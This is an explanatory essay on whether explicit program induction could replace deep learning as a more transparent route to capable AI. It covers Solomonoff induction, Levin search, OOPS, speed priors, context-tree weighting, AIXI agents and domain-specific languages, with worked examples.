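# Could explicit program induction replace deep learning as a safer route to capable AI?

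## What program induction is and why it might be safer

Program induction is a learning method in which a computer searches for programs that reproduce the data it has, then runs them to predict new data. Given the numbers 2, 4 and 8, it might find the program "start at 2 and keep doubling", which predicts 16. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal form of the method in 1964, and computer scientists have built practical versions for decades, mostly for small, well-defined problems.

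Today's leading AI systems instead use deep learning, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's output matches its training data. What the network learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read like a sentence or a formula. A program, however, is text that a person who knows the language can read. Some AI safety researchers therefore hope that a capable system that learned by program induction might be easier to inspect than a neural network, and that its builders might have more control over what it assumes about the world.

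### Adjusting weights, searching for programs

A neural network starts as blocks of random numbers, called weights. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), describes blocks with dimensions like 4096 by 512 by 1024, or about two billion weights each. The network uses these weights in a long series of multiplications and additions that turn an input (the first half of a sentence, say) into an output (a guess at the next word). Its first guesses are worthless. The training procedure, gradient descent, then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have made the guess slightly better, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody decides what a particular weight should stand for. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as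 "grown more than they are built".

A program inductor starts with a programming language and some examples of inputs and outputs. The language supplies building blocks, such as adding two numbers, reversing a list or rotating a picture. The inductor combines these blocks into candidate programs, runs each one, and discards any whose output doesn't match the examples.

Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, who together founded a prize for progress on reasoning puzzles, compare deep learning with program search in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024). They describe a deep learning model as a function with numbers that gradient descent adjusts. The main obstacle is data, because the training examples have to cover the range of possible cases densely. In program search, the model is a graph of operations from a small language, and learning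 means trying out combinations of them. A few examples can be enough, but the number of combinations is an obstacle. A language with twenty operations allows 400 programs of two steps and about ten trillion of ten steps.

Gradient descent offers no easy way around that number, because programs change in jumps. When a neural network's weight changes by a thousandth, the error changes slightly too, and gradient descent uses that change to choose the next adjustment. A program has no intermediate steps between a plus sign and a multiplication sign, and replacing one with the other usually changes the output completely. A program that is one symbol away from correct may therefore look no better than a random one.

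When the search succeeds, it finds a program that stays exact on inputs far from the examples. Chollet illustrates this with addition. A program that adds two numbers digit by digit gives the right answer for numbers of any length, including lengths not seen during learning, while a function fitted to many sums may become inaccurate on unfamiliar numbers. In 2024 Chollet went much further and argued that language models fail at the slightest novelty. That claim has not held up well, though his comparison of programs with fitted functions has held up better.

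### Weighing the programs that fit

More than one program usually fits the data. Suppose the task is again to predict the number after 2, 4, 8, and the search has found three programs that reproduce the list. A program's length can be measured in bits, the zeros and ones needed to write it down. The lengths below are made up for illustration.

| Rule | Length | Starting weight | Share after 2, 4, 8 | Next number |
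|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: double the previous number | 10 bits | 2^(-10) | about 88% | 16 |
| B: the nth number is n² − n + 2 | 13 bits | 2^(-13) | about 11% | 14 |
| C: repeat the list 2, 4, 8 | 16 bits | 2^(-16) | about 1% | 2 |

Each rule is a hypothesis, a candidate account of where the data came from. The weight a learner gives a hypothesis before seeing any data is its prior. Here the prior is 2 to the power of minus the length, so every extra bit halves it. The data then do their work by elimination. A program that prints the odd numbers might take only 9 bits and start with twice the weight of rule A, but its output begins 1, 3, 5, and it drops out. The weight of a hypothesis after the data have come in is its posterior. To get it, the learner takes the survivors and rescales their weights to add up to one. The three starting weights stand in the ratio 64 to 8 to 1, which makes 73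 parts in all, and 64 of 73 is about 88%. (Some hypotheses give probabilities instead of definite outputs. For those, the learner multiplies the prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and then rescales in the same way.)

Rules A and B reproduce the numbers 2, 4 and 8 equally well, so the data alone don't favor 16 over 14. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one explanation when several fit the data. Here the bias is a preference for short programs in one particular language, so it changes with the language. If the language had a built-in operation for formulas like rule B, shrinking that rule to 8 bits, the ratio would become 64 to 256 to 1 and the learner would put about 80% on 14. Every learner needs an inductive bias. In a neural network, the bias arises from the architecture, the random starting point and the training procedure together, and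 no one has written it out. The program inductor's bias is its language plus its rule for weighing length.

The example can also show how much a wrong preference hurts the learner's forecasts. A standard way to score a forecast is the logarithmic loss, which is higher the less probability the forecast gave to what then happened. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome given 50% and 2 bits for one given 25%. Suppose the fourth number turns out to be 14. The learner had given it 11%, so its loss is about 3.2 bits. But 14 also eliminates rules A and C, which leaves rule B with all the weight, and if B is the true rule, the learner has no further loss. Its total loss is then about 3.2 bits more than that of somebody who had known rule B from the beginning, however long the sequence runs.

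### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's idea was to do this with every program at once. Fix a general-purpose programming language, and for any string of data x define

M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x.

M(x) is the probability that a computer's output begins with x when its program is chosen by fair coin flips. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2^(-10), and M(x) adds up these probabilities for every program whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely adds unused bits to one already counted. The predicted probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). The method can handle noisy data because a program can store the unpredictable part directly, which adds one bit to its length for each bit of noise. The lecture notes *AIXI and universal intelligence* (Grigoryan, 2026) introduce the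 construction as a formalization of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. This description is fair if "simpler" means "shorter as a program".

Over a sequence of any length, the total loss of Solomonoff's mixture exceeds that of any computable predictor (any forecasting method that a computer could run) by at most a constant. The constant depends only on the predictor's complexity, and is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its forecasts. As in the toy example, this bound holds because the mixture already contains the predictor with a weight of about 2^(-length), so the probability the mixture gives the data is always at least that fraction of the probability the predictor gives. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits to write down, then over a million observations the mixture does worse by at most about a hundredth of a bit per observation.

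This has two limitations. The constant can be huge, because a good predictor of English text, for example, may need an enormous program. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so switching languages changes a program's length by at most the length of the interpreter. That difference hardly matters with unlimited data, but it can matter a lot with only three numbers, as rule B's rise from 11% to 80% showed.

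The larger problem is that nobody can compute M(x). Computing the sum requires knowing which programs eventually print x. A program that has run for a week without printing anything may print x tomorrow or may run forever without printing it, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell the two cases apart. One can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total rises toward the true value, but there is no way to know how much is still missing.

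No computable method can deliver the same guarantee, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed with a diagonal argument cited in Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence of zeros and ones in which each next symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is itself computable, since a program can generate it by running the predictor and doing the opposite, so some other program forecasts it perfectly. A system that runs on a real computer therefore has to be bad at some learnable sequences. Designers can choose which ones to give up by limiting the language, the running time or the number of programs under consideration, and practical program induction consists largely of such choices. Wyeth is also lukewarm about the ideal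 itself, because Solomonoff's mixture is optimal among the distributions that can be approximated from below in the manner just described, a class Wyeth calls arguably contrived.

### Some vocabulary

Program synthesis, the broader term, covers any automatic construction of a program, whether from examples, a formal specification or a description in plain English. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a review of the field, traces its oldest branch to the 1960s, when researchers began deriving programs from logical proofs. To get a sorting program that way, one specifies that the output must contain the same items as the input, in order, and the system extracts the program from a proof that such an output always exists. Program induction is the branch that works from examples, and more than one program always fits the examples. If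 the only example turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, then a proper sorting program fits, and so does a program that prints 1, 2, 3 whatever the input. A complete specification would exclude the second program, but in induction only the prior or another example can exclude it.

Much of the practical work uses a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of problem. A DSL for spreadsheet columns would have operations for cutting and joining text but none for rotating pictures.

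Some writers now confuse the terminology by describing deep learning itself as program synthesis, on the hypothesis that gradient descent ends up assembling something like programs inside the network. A reader who knew the older field objected that the term already has about sixty years of history, and that brute-force enumeration of programs is the first technique taught in an introductory course, whereas the new usage takes "synthesis" to mean something other than brute force. The same reader found that the argument made sense with "Solomonoff induction" substituted for "program synthesis". The word "program" has become ambiguous too. Chollet, who sharply distinguishes program induction from deep learning, also calls a language model a database of "skill programs", by which he means functions stored in weights.

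The objection seems right, and the distinction it draws is central to safety. A network may well compute something like a program, but its builders cannot print that program out. An explicit program is a hypothesis written in a programming language with defined meaning, so people can read it, run it one line at a time, and change a line to see what happens. A long explicit program may still be hard to understand.

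### The ARC-AGI tests

Comparisons between program induction and deep learning often use ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that Chollet began in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it already has. Versions 1 and 2 consist of static puzzles on colored grids. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule, which is different for every task, and apply it to a new grid. Knoop and Chollet explain that in the first version the rules draw only on things people learn in childhood, like counting and basic geometry, and that competitors get two guesses per task on 100 puzzles that the organizers keep private. These tasks suit program induction because a computer can treat each grid as a table of numbers and check whether a candidate program turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. Version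 3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to learn the controls and the goal by playing.

### The safety case

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced a search for an alternative to gradient descent that would be "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, credits the ideas behind the search to Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and himself. MIRI's description is broad enough to cover almost any replacement for gradient descent, including program induction.

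Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has publicly complained about the billions of inscrutable numbers inside large models. Wyeth opens with one such complaint, a 2022 tweet, and admits to not knowing precisely what alternative Yudkowsky had in mind. Based on the clean functional programs that MIRI used to publish, Wyeth guesses that it was a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence, with careful comments explaining its "precisely chosen" prior and its decision rules. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, adds that the security mentioned in the tweet meant security against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Nobody in this exchange offers a worked-out design for such an algorithm, and Wyeth and 1a3orn both describe the idea in order to argue against it. The idea is easier to assess as three separate claims, since any one of them could be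 true even if the others are false.

One claim is that people can read the hypotheses. Before relying on a system, an inspector could look up what it has concluded, notice that it has settled on rule B when the truth is doubling, and correct it. This requires that people can read what the system has learned, not just its learning algorithm. Byrnes asks whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would be in the human-written source code. If so, the code would have to be impossibly long to hold all such facts. If not, the code defines a learning algorithm that finds the facts for itself, and such an algorithm can be short and clear even if its results are not. GPT-3's training algorithm was fairly simple too. A defender can reply that a program inductor stores its conclusions in a known format, with named parts that do identifiable jobs, even if there are a billion of them. Wyeth, however,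 expects a short algorithm to learn and rewrite itself into something that looks like noise.

Builders could also choose the prior deliberately. Because they write the language and the weighting rule, they can give some hypotheses more weight than others and exclude some altogether. Security engineers similarly restrict how software may be constructed, because securing an arbitrary program afterward is much harder. For example, no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but in a language without open-ended loops or recursion every program stops, so nobody has to check. One commenter under Wyeth's post suggests a similar benefit for decision-making. An agent whose probability distribution is tightly bounded would be immune to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.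 As the commenter says, that would block one particular failure, but a safe system has to block all of them.

The last claim is that a system could use the learner's uncertainty to act more safely. After seeing 2, 4, 8, the learner has a list of rival explanations, each with a probability, and a system that acts on its predictions could check that list. If an action looks harmless under rule A but disastrous under rule B, which has an 11% probability, the system could refuse to act or ask a human first. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are for the next word and don't come with a list of competing explanations. The safeguard depends on the list including the right explanation or something close to it. If the true rule is a fourth program that the search never reached, the probabilities of the three listed rules (88%, 11% and 1%) will still add up to 100%, so they won't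 reveal that a rule is missing.

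## Searching and averaging over all short programs

If a learner's list of possible explanations might not include the right one, the list can be expanded to include every program. But some programs run forever, and a search that waits for one of them to finish never reaches the next. Levin search, published by the computer scientist Leonid Levin in 1973, avoids this problem by running all programs side by side and giving shorter ones a larger share of the time.

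### Levin search

The search works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i - length of p) steps, starting each from the beginning. In phase 10, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets a single step. Whenever a program produces output, the search checks that output against the data and stops at the first match. If a phase ends without a match, the next one doubles every program's step limit and admits programs one bit longer. A program that loops forever runs only until it reaches its limit in each phase.

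Suppose a program of L bits reproduces the data in t steps. Phase i allows it 2^(i - L) steps, so it first has enough time to finish when i is L plus the base-2 logarithm of t, rounded up. Under the common convention that no program may be the beginning of a longer one, the sum of 2^(-length) over all programs cannot exceed 1. The allowances in phase i are 2^i times the terms of that sum, so the phase takes at most 2^i steps. All the earlier phases together take fewer than 2^i steps, so the whole search takes fewer than 2^(i+1), which is at most four times 2^L × t.

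For a program that needs 1,000 steps, the allowance has to reach 1,024, so the search ends ten phases after the program first enters it. A search for a 20-bit program ends in phase 30 and takes about 2 billion steps in total, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. A search for a 100-bit program ends in phase 110 and takes about 2.6 × 10^33 steps, which would take some 80 million years at a billion billion steps per second. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, count every string of bits as a program to try, which multiplies the number of steps in phase i by i and brings the 20-bit search to about 62 billion steps. With either count, each extra bit of program length at least doubles the number of steps.

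A hundred bits is about 14 characters of plain text. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) does a similar calculation for simple enumeration, which tries programs in order of length. With 128 possible characters, there are about 1.2 × 10^21 ten-character programs. The paper also gives a bound showing that such a search needs little data. If some ten-character program is correct, about 570 random examples are enough to be 95% sure that the first program to fit them all is wrong on at most a tenth of new cases.

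Levin search is arguably the best possible method. Any cleverer way of solving the same problem is itself a program, so Levin search runs it too, and is slower by at most a constant factor, however large the problem gets. The factor is about 2^L, where L is now the length of the cleverer program. Levin himself has said that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was also unimpressed by such guarantees, writing in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe.

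Levin search tries programs in order of their length plus the logarithm of their running time, a quantity known as Levin complexity, so the first program it finds isn't always the shortest. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps finishes in phase 30, but a 25-bit program that takes 10 steps finishes in phase 29 and ends the search. *The program is still there* (2026) still uses 2 to the power of Levin complexity as the standard upper bound on the computation needed for program search, more than fifty years after Levin's paper.

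### Attempts to beat the exponent

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to get rid of the huge multiplier. The algorithm starts from a formal specification of the function to compute, such as a slow program already known to be correct, and splits the computer's time among three processes. One of them gets 10% and goes through all formal proofs, shortest first, looking for a proof that some program computes the specified function within some time bound. Another 10% goes to calculating what these bounds come to for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes to running whichever proven program currently has the lowest bound, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, until one finishes. The total time is at most

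5 × t + d × s + c,

where t is the proven time bound of any correct program one cares to compare with, s is the time needed to calculate that bound, and c and d are constants that don't depend on the input. Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. Given only the schoolbook method, which takes about 2n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, the algorithm would on large enough matrices run at most about five times slower than any faster method with a provable, easily calculated time bound, even if nobody had discovered that method yet.

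The exponential running time is now in c, which grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof. A proof of only 1,000 bits, about the size of a one-line text message, puts c above 10^300 steps. Hutter admits the bounds on the constants are tremendous. The algorithm is also poorly suited to induction, because it can run a program only after proving that the program computes the right function, and a learner with only examples has no specification of that function. At best, the method could speed up a predictor that someone had already specified.

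Levin's and Hutter's methods start each new problem from scratch. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) instead stores every program that worked. It spends half its search time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and the other half on fresh programs. The fresh programs can copy stored code, edit it, or make its instructions more likely to be tried during the rest of the search.

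The main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n - 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program solves every size, so searching among programs is far easier than searching among sequences of moves. Even so, OOPS got no further than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then started it on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos. After about 0.3 days it found a recursive program that does this for any n. It then found a ten-instruction program for the Hanoi puzzle that solved every size up to 30 disks. The whole run took about four days and tested some 94 billion beginnings of programs.

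The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions in the ones-and-twos program, which happen to be useful for building another recursive procedure. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster and that it would otherwise have taken years. The system did transfer what it learned from one task to another, and people can read how it did so. But Schmidhuber had also helped it a good deal by supplying an instruction for moving a disk and two for relabeling pegs, and by making them easy for the search to reach. He calculates that cutting the language from 73 instructions to the seven used in the core of the solution would have given that core a probability of about one in a million. With the practice task and all 73 instructions, the full solution had a probability of about one in ten billion. A person who knew which seven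 instructions to keep could therefore have helped the search more than everything it learned.

OOPS's search time also still grows exponentially with the length of any new code it has to find. Schmidhuber calculated that a version running on a computer with the mass of the Sun, at the physical limits of computation, might find an additional 200-bit program in a minute but would still fail to find additional 300-bit programs for centuries.

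Even within a single task, a surprising observation can force a search to start over, because the shortest program that fits the new data may look nothing like the previous one. *What program structures enable efficient induction?*, a forum post from 2024, suggests building hypotheses from loosely connected parts, so that a wrong prediction would usually require changing only one. People revise their views in roughly this way, and programmers fix bugs this way. The post sketches the idea but doesn't provide a working algorithm.

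### The speed prior

Levin search returns one program. A learner that is to give probabilities, like the 88% and 11% in the example of 2, 4, 8, has to add up the weights of many programs. Since nobody can compute Solomonoff's version of that sum, Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative in 2002, the speed prior, under which slow programs count for less. Up to a constant factor, a program that prints the data in t steps has the weight

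2^(-2 × length) / t.

Filan and colleagues study this prior and a variant of their own, which gives a program that runs for t steps a weight of 2^(-length) / t. Doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit of length. The strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. One can therefore run the programs in phases, as in Levin search, stop at some point, and know the maximum weight still missing, which is impossible with Solomonoff's sum.

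After k phases, the programs not yet counted can add at most 2^(-k) to Schmidhuber's sum, but up to 2/(k + 1) to the sum in the variant. Limiting the missing part to one thousandth takes 10 phases in the first case and 1,999 in the second, and each phase takes more than twice as much computation as the one before. The missing part also has to be small compared with the probability of the data, which can shrink exponentially as the data get longer. Filan and colleagues use this to derive the computation times below. A "fast program" here is one whose running time grows only as a polynomial (such as n² or n³) in the length n of the data.

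| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the worst case | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| Cost on data from a fast program | Polynomial in n | Exponential in n |
| Errors on noiseless data from a fast program | Grow at most as log n | Grow at most as log n |
| Noisy data from a fast source | No known guarantee | Nearly as good as Solomonoff's mixture |

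The left column combines polynomial running time with few errors, but the polynomial includes a factor of about 2^(2 × length), where the length is that of the program behind the data. The exponent is twice that of Levin search, and for a 100-bit program the factor is about 10^60. Filan and colleagues call the algorithms "impractical-seeming" and leave practical uses to later work.

### Averaging exactly over a smaller class

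Context-tree weighting, a data-compression method from 1995, instead excludes almost all programs so that it can average over the rest exactly and quickly. The remaining programs are rules in which the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last D bits, called its context. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) explain the method and adapt it to agents in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*.

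Each rule makes its predictions by counting. If a context has so far led to a zeros and b ones, the probability that the next bit is a one is

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

This formula, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator, amounts to starting both counts at one half. The probability of a one is 1/2 before any data and falls to 1/4 after a single zero.

In this example, the string is 010101, the symbol before it is a 1, and the maximum context is one bit. There are two rules to average. The memoryless rule ignores the context and keeps one pair of counts. It gives the six symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2 and 5/12, and their product is 5/1024, or about 0.005. A fair coin would give 1/64, or about 0.016. The memoryless rule does worse than the coin because it favors whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, and in this string the other symbol always comes next.

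The one-symbol rule keeps separate counts for what follows a 1 and what follows a 0. A 0 follows a 1 three times, and the estimator gives those three symbols a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16. A 1 follows a 0 three times, with the same probability, so the rule gives the whole string a probability of 25/256, or about 0.098. With equal starting weights, the mixture gives the string the average of the two rules' probabilities, about 0.051. The one-symbol rule gave the string exactly 20 times the probability that the memoryless rule did, so its weight rises from 50% to about 95%. It now gives a probability of 7/8 that the next symbol is 0, while the memoryless rule gives 1/2. The mixture's probability is about 86%.

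With longer contexts, the rules form trees. The root of the full tree is the empty context, and each branch adds one older bit. For every context s, let K(s) be the probability that the KT estimator gives to the bits that followed s. The weighted probability W(s) is then

W(s) = K(s), if s already has D bits;

W(s) = 1/2 × K(s) + 1/2 × W(0s) × W(1s), otherwise.

The first half of the second line represents looking no further back, and the second half represents splitting the context according to one more bit. At depth 1, this is the calculation just made. At greater depths, multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every possible tree, with less weight on trees that have more splits, which preserves the preference for short descriptions. There are 5 trees at depth 2, 26 at depth 3, 458,330 at depth 5 and about 210 billion at depth 6. But a new bit changes only the D + 1 contexts along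 one path from the root, so updating those is enough to update the average over all the trees.

This works because trees that treat a context in the same way use the same counts, so the computer needs to store those counts only once. There is no comparable shortcut for programs in a general-purpose language, so Levin search has to run each one separately.

But context trees severely limit what the method can learn. For example, a very short program can print the sequence 01 0011 000111 and so on, in which the runs get longer by one each time, and OOPS learned something similar as its practice task. A context tree can't tell runs apart once they exceed D bits, so it can never learn when such a run will end. More data doesn't help, and a larger D only postpones the failure.

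### AIXI

So far the learner only predicts. In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to an agent that acts, and called it AIXI. The setting is a repeated exchange in which the agent sends an action, and its surroundings (the environment) return an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI treats the environment as an unknown program that reads actions and writes observations and rewards. It keeps all the programs that reproduce the history so far, with a weight of 2^(-length) each, and uses them to predict what would follow each possible action. Write P(o, r | h, a) for the resulting probability of observation o and reward r after history h and action a. The value of a history with m steps left is then

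V_m(h) = the maximum over actions a of the sum over all o and r of P(o, r | h, a) × [r + V_(m-1)(h followed by a, o, r)],

with V_0 equal to zero. The agent takes the action that achieves the maximum. In other words, it averages over what the environment might do and assumes that it will itself choose well at every later step.

AIXI is incomputable because it relies on Solomonoff induction. Hutter described a version limited to programs of at most l bits and t steps per action, but its computing time per action is on the order of t × 2^l, which again grows exponentially with the maximum program length.

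AIXI's guarantees are weaker than those for prediction. A predictor with a poor prior makes some extra errors and then recovers, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an example by Jan Leike and Hutter, the "dogmatic prior", which gives high probability to an environment where the agent never receives reward again if it departs from some arbitrary routine. An agent with this prior may follow the routine forever and never see the evidence that would correct it. Because the choice of programming language determines the prior, it can permanently prevent an agent from learning to act well, whereas it adds at most a constant to a predictor's errors.

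### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built the first practical agent modeled directly on AIXI, often called MC-AIXI-CTW. They replaced the two parts of AIXI that are impossible to compute, using context-tree weighting instead of the mixture over all programs and random sampling instead of the sum over all futures. The context-tree weighting uses a separate tree for each bit of the observation and reward.

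Computing the full sum is infeasible even for small problems. In the largest test, an action takes 2 bits and the observation and reward together take 24, so looking four steps ahead would mean checking about 2^104 possible futures. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples a few hundred or thousand futures from the learned model. It favors actions that did well in earlier samples and keeps a running average of the reward that followed each one. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, updates its trees when the real observation arrives, and repeats the cycle. The time per cycle doesn't grow with the length of the history.

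The agent started each of nine tasks without knowing the rules. The tasks included small mazes, tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against one with a predictable habit, and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. In "Tiger", the agent must choose between a door hiding gold and one hiding a tiger, and can listen first for a penalty. In "Extended Tiger", it must also stand up before it can open a door, but it can hear the tiger only while seated. Veness and colleagues report that on the eight smaller tasks the agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, and came close to the best possible score with enough experience and search. The table gives the resources it needed to get that close on five of the tasks, using a workstation with eight processor cores.

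| Task | Moves of experience | Sampled futures per move | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

Half a million moves is a lot of practice for tic-tac-toe. The counting rules don't include the idea of a line of three, so the agent has to gather statistics for many board positions separately.

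When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that plans only the first move and plays randomly after it, the scores on most tasks hardly changed. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the tree search averaged a reward of 3.97 per move and the simpler method averaged -0.97. On the other tasks, the agent mainly needed a good predictive model.

The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent couldn't see the 17-by-17 maze. On each move it received 16 bits describing adjacent walls, ghosts and food in a direct line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view, probably in part because its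 contexts went back only 96 bits, or about four moves. The agent improved steadily, but the best possible score is unknown, so the test doesn't show how far it remained from good play.

Veness and colleagues name the restricted class of models as a main limitation and say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They also had to force it to try random actions. In theory, such an agent explores whenever the information it would gain is worth the reward it gives up, but no computer can plan far enough ahead to calculate when that is.

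### What came after

Later agents have extended the class of models while still building on it. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) combines several context-tree models, each using its own representation of the history, and shifts weight among them as the agent gains experience. The agent still plans by Monte Carlo tree search.

The most recent work is largely theoretical. AIXI and the agents built on it have always planned with a learned world model, which predicts what will happen. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present AIQI, an agent without a world model. AIQI uses universal induction to predict how much reward will follow if it takes a given action now and then acts as usual. It chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, except for a small fraction of the time, when it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes as close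 to optimal behavior as one likes, provided that its hypotheses include the true one about its own future rewards. They also tested a computable approximation.

When AIQI learns from another player's actions, it can make mistakes that a planner would not. Kim and Lee construct a game in which pressing button 1 every time earns the full reward, starting with button 1 but later pressing another button earns nothing, and starting with any other button earns a small reward. If the past player usually started with button 1 but later pressed another button, the average reward after starting with button 1 is low, so AIQI avoids it. A planner with a model of the game would find that pressing button 1 every time earns the full reward. AIQI also makes it less useful for people to read a system's hypotheses, because its hypotheses are about amounts of reward and don't describe what the agent expects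 to happen in the world.

Other recent papers suggest that practical progress has been slow. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes practical approximations of AIXI as an area of interest, but still cites the agent by Veness and colleagues as its example. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the same agent and concedes that this theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. It also points out that training a very large network to predict internet text can count as approximating universal compression under limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. If that's right, neural networks can also approximate Solomonoff's ideal, so the case for explicit programs has to rest on their being explicit rather than on their closeness to that ideal.

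### Universality or speed

No fast predictor can learn everything that fast programs generate, whatever the hardware. Filan and colleagues show this by applying Putnam's argument to running time. If a predictor runs in polynomial time, a fast program can generate a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step, because generating it takes little more computation than running the predictor.

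A designer therefore has to give up some generality or some speed. Levin search and the speed priors can learn any computable pattern, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the length of the program. Context-tree weighting processes each new bit almost instantly but can't learn to count. One compromise, which Vladimir Vovk described in 1989, is a predictor that runs in polynomial time once someone has fixed a limit on the running time and complexity of the sources it should learn. It has a guarantee for sources within that limit, but there are always slightly slower ones that it cannot predict.

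Another compromise is to keep the search but change the programming language. Search time depends on the length of the right program, and a language with suitable building blocks can make that program much shorter. Shortening it from 100 bits to 20 divides the time Levin search takes by 2^80, or about 10^24. However, programs that are longer in the new language become harder to find, and programs it can't express can't be found at all.

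## Program synthesis in small languages

The main attraction of a domain-specific language (DSL) is that well-chosen operations can make solutions short enough to find by brute force. A language with 20 operations allows 20^3 = 8,000 programs of three steps and 20^6 = 64 million of six. A computer that tests a million programs per second can test all 64 million in about a minute, so brute force is enough if most problems have a solution of six steps or fewer.

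These counts assume that every operation takes one input, so each program is a chain. Operations that combine two inputs, like addition, make programs branch. If all 20 operations took two inputs, a full program would contain 7 operations at depth three and 63 at depth six, and there would be about 1.3 billion and 10^82 such programs, respectively. Even a small language therefore helps only with problems that have short solutions in it.

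Adding operations to a language lets it express more solutions but slows the search for all of them. Going from 20 operations to 40 multiplies the number of six-step chains by 64. Designers therefore leave out whatever they don't expect to need. If a problem turns out to need a missing operation, the search either runs until someone stops it or returns a program that fits the examples by accident.

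Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, describes a DSL as a way for people to pass on what they know about the solution, because it steers the learner toward hypotheses more likely to hold up on new data. In one of the survey's examples, a learned program uses tracking data to decide whether a laboratory mouse is sniffing another. It returns yes if the two mice are close together or if their accelerations differ only slightly. Its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network. That's impressive for such a short rule, but the language came with functions for selecting distances and accelerations, so somebody had already decided that these were worth looking at.

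### A prior from a grammar

Going through programs in order of size treats all operations alike, whereas a probabilistic grammar gives each one its own probability. In a toy language for lists of numbers, for example, a program might at each step either stop, with probability 1/2, or apply one of four operations: sort the list (1/4), reverse it (1/8), double every number (1/16) or drop the first number (1/16). A program's prior is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so "sort, then reverse" gets 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/64. This is the same 2^(-length) prior as before, with a length of 2 bits for sorting, 3 for reversing and 1 for stopping.

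Best-first enumeration tests programs in order of these probabilities, from highest to lowest. It keeps a list of finished and unfinished programs and repeatedly removes the most probable one. If that program is finished, the search runs it on the examples. If not, the search extends it by one step in every possible way and adds the results to the list. An extension can only lower a program's probability, so no later program can be more probable than a finished one at the top of the list.

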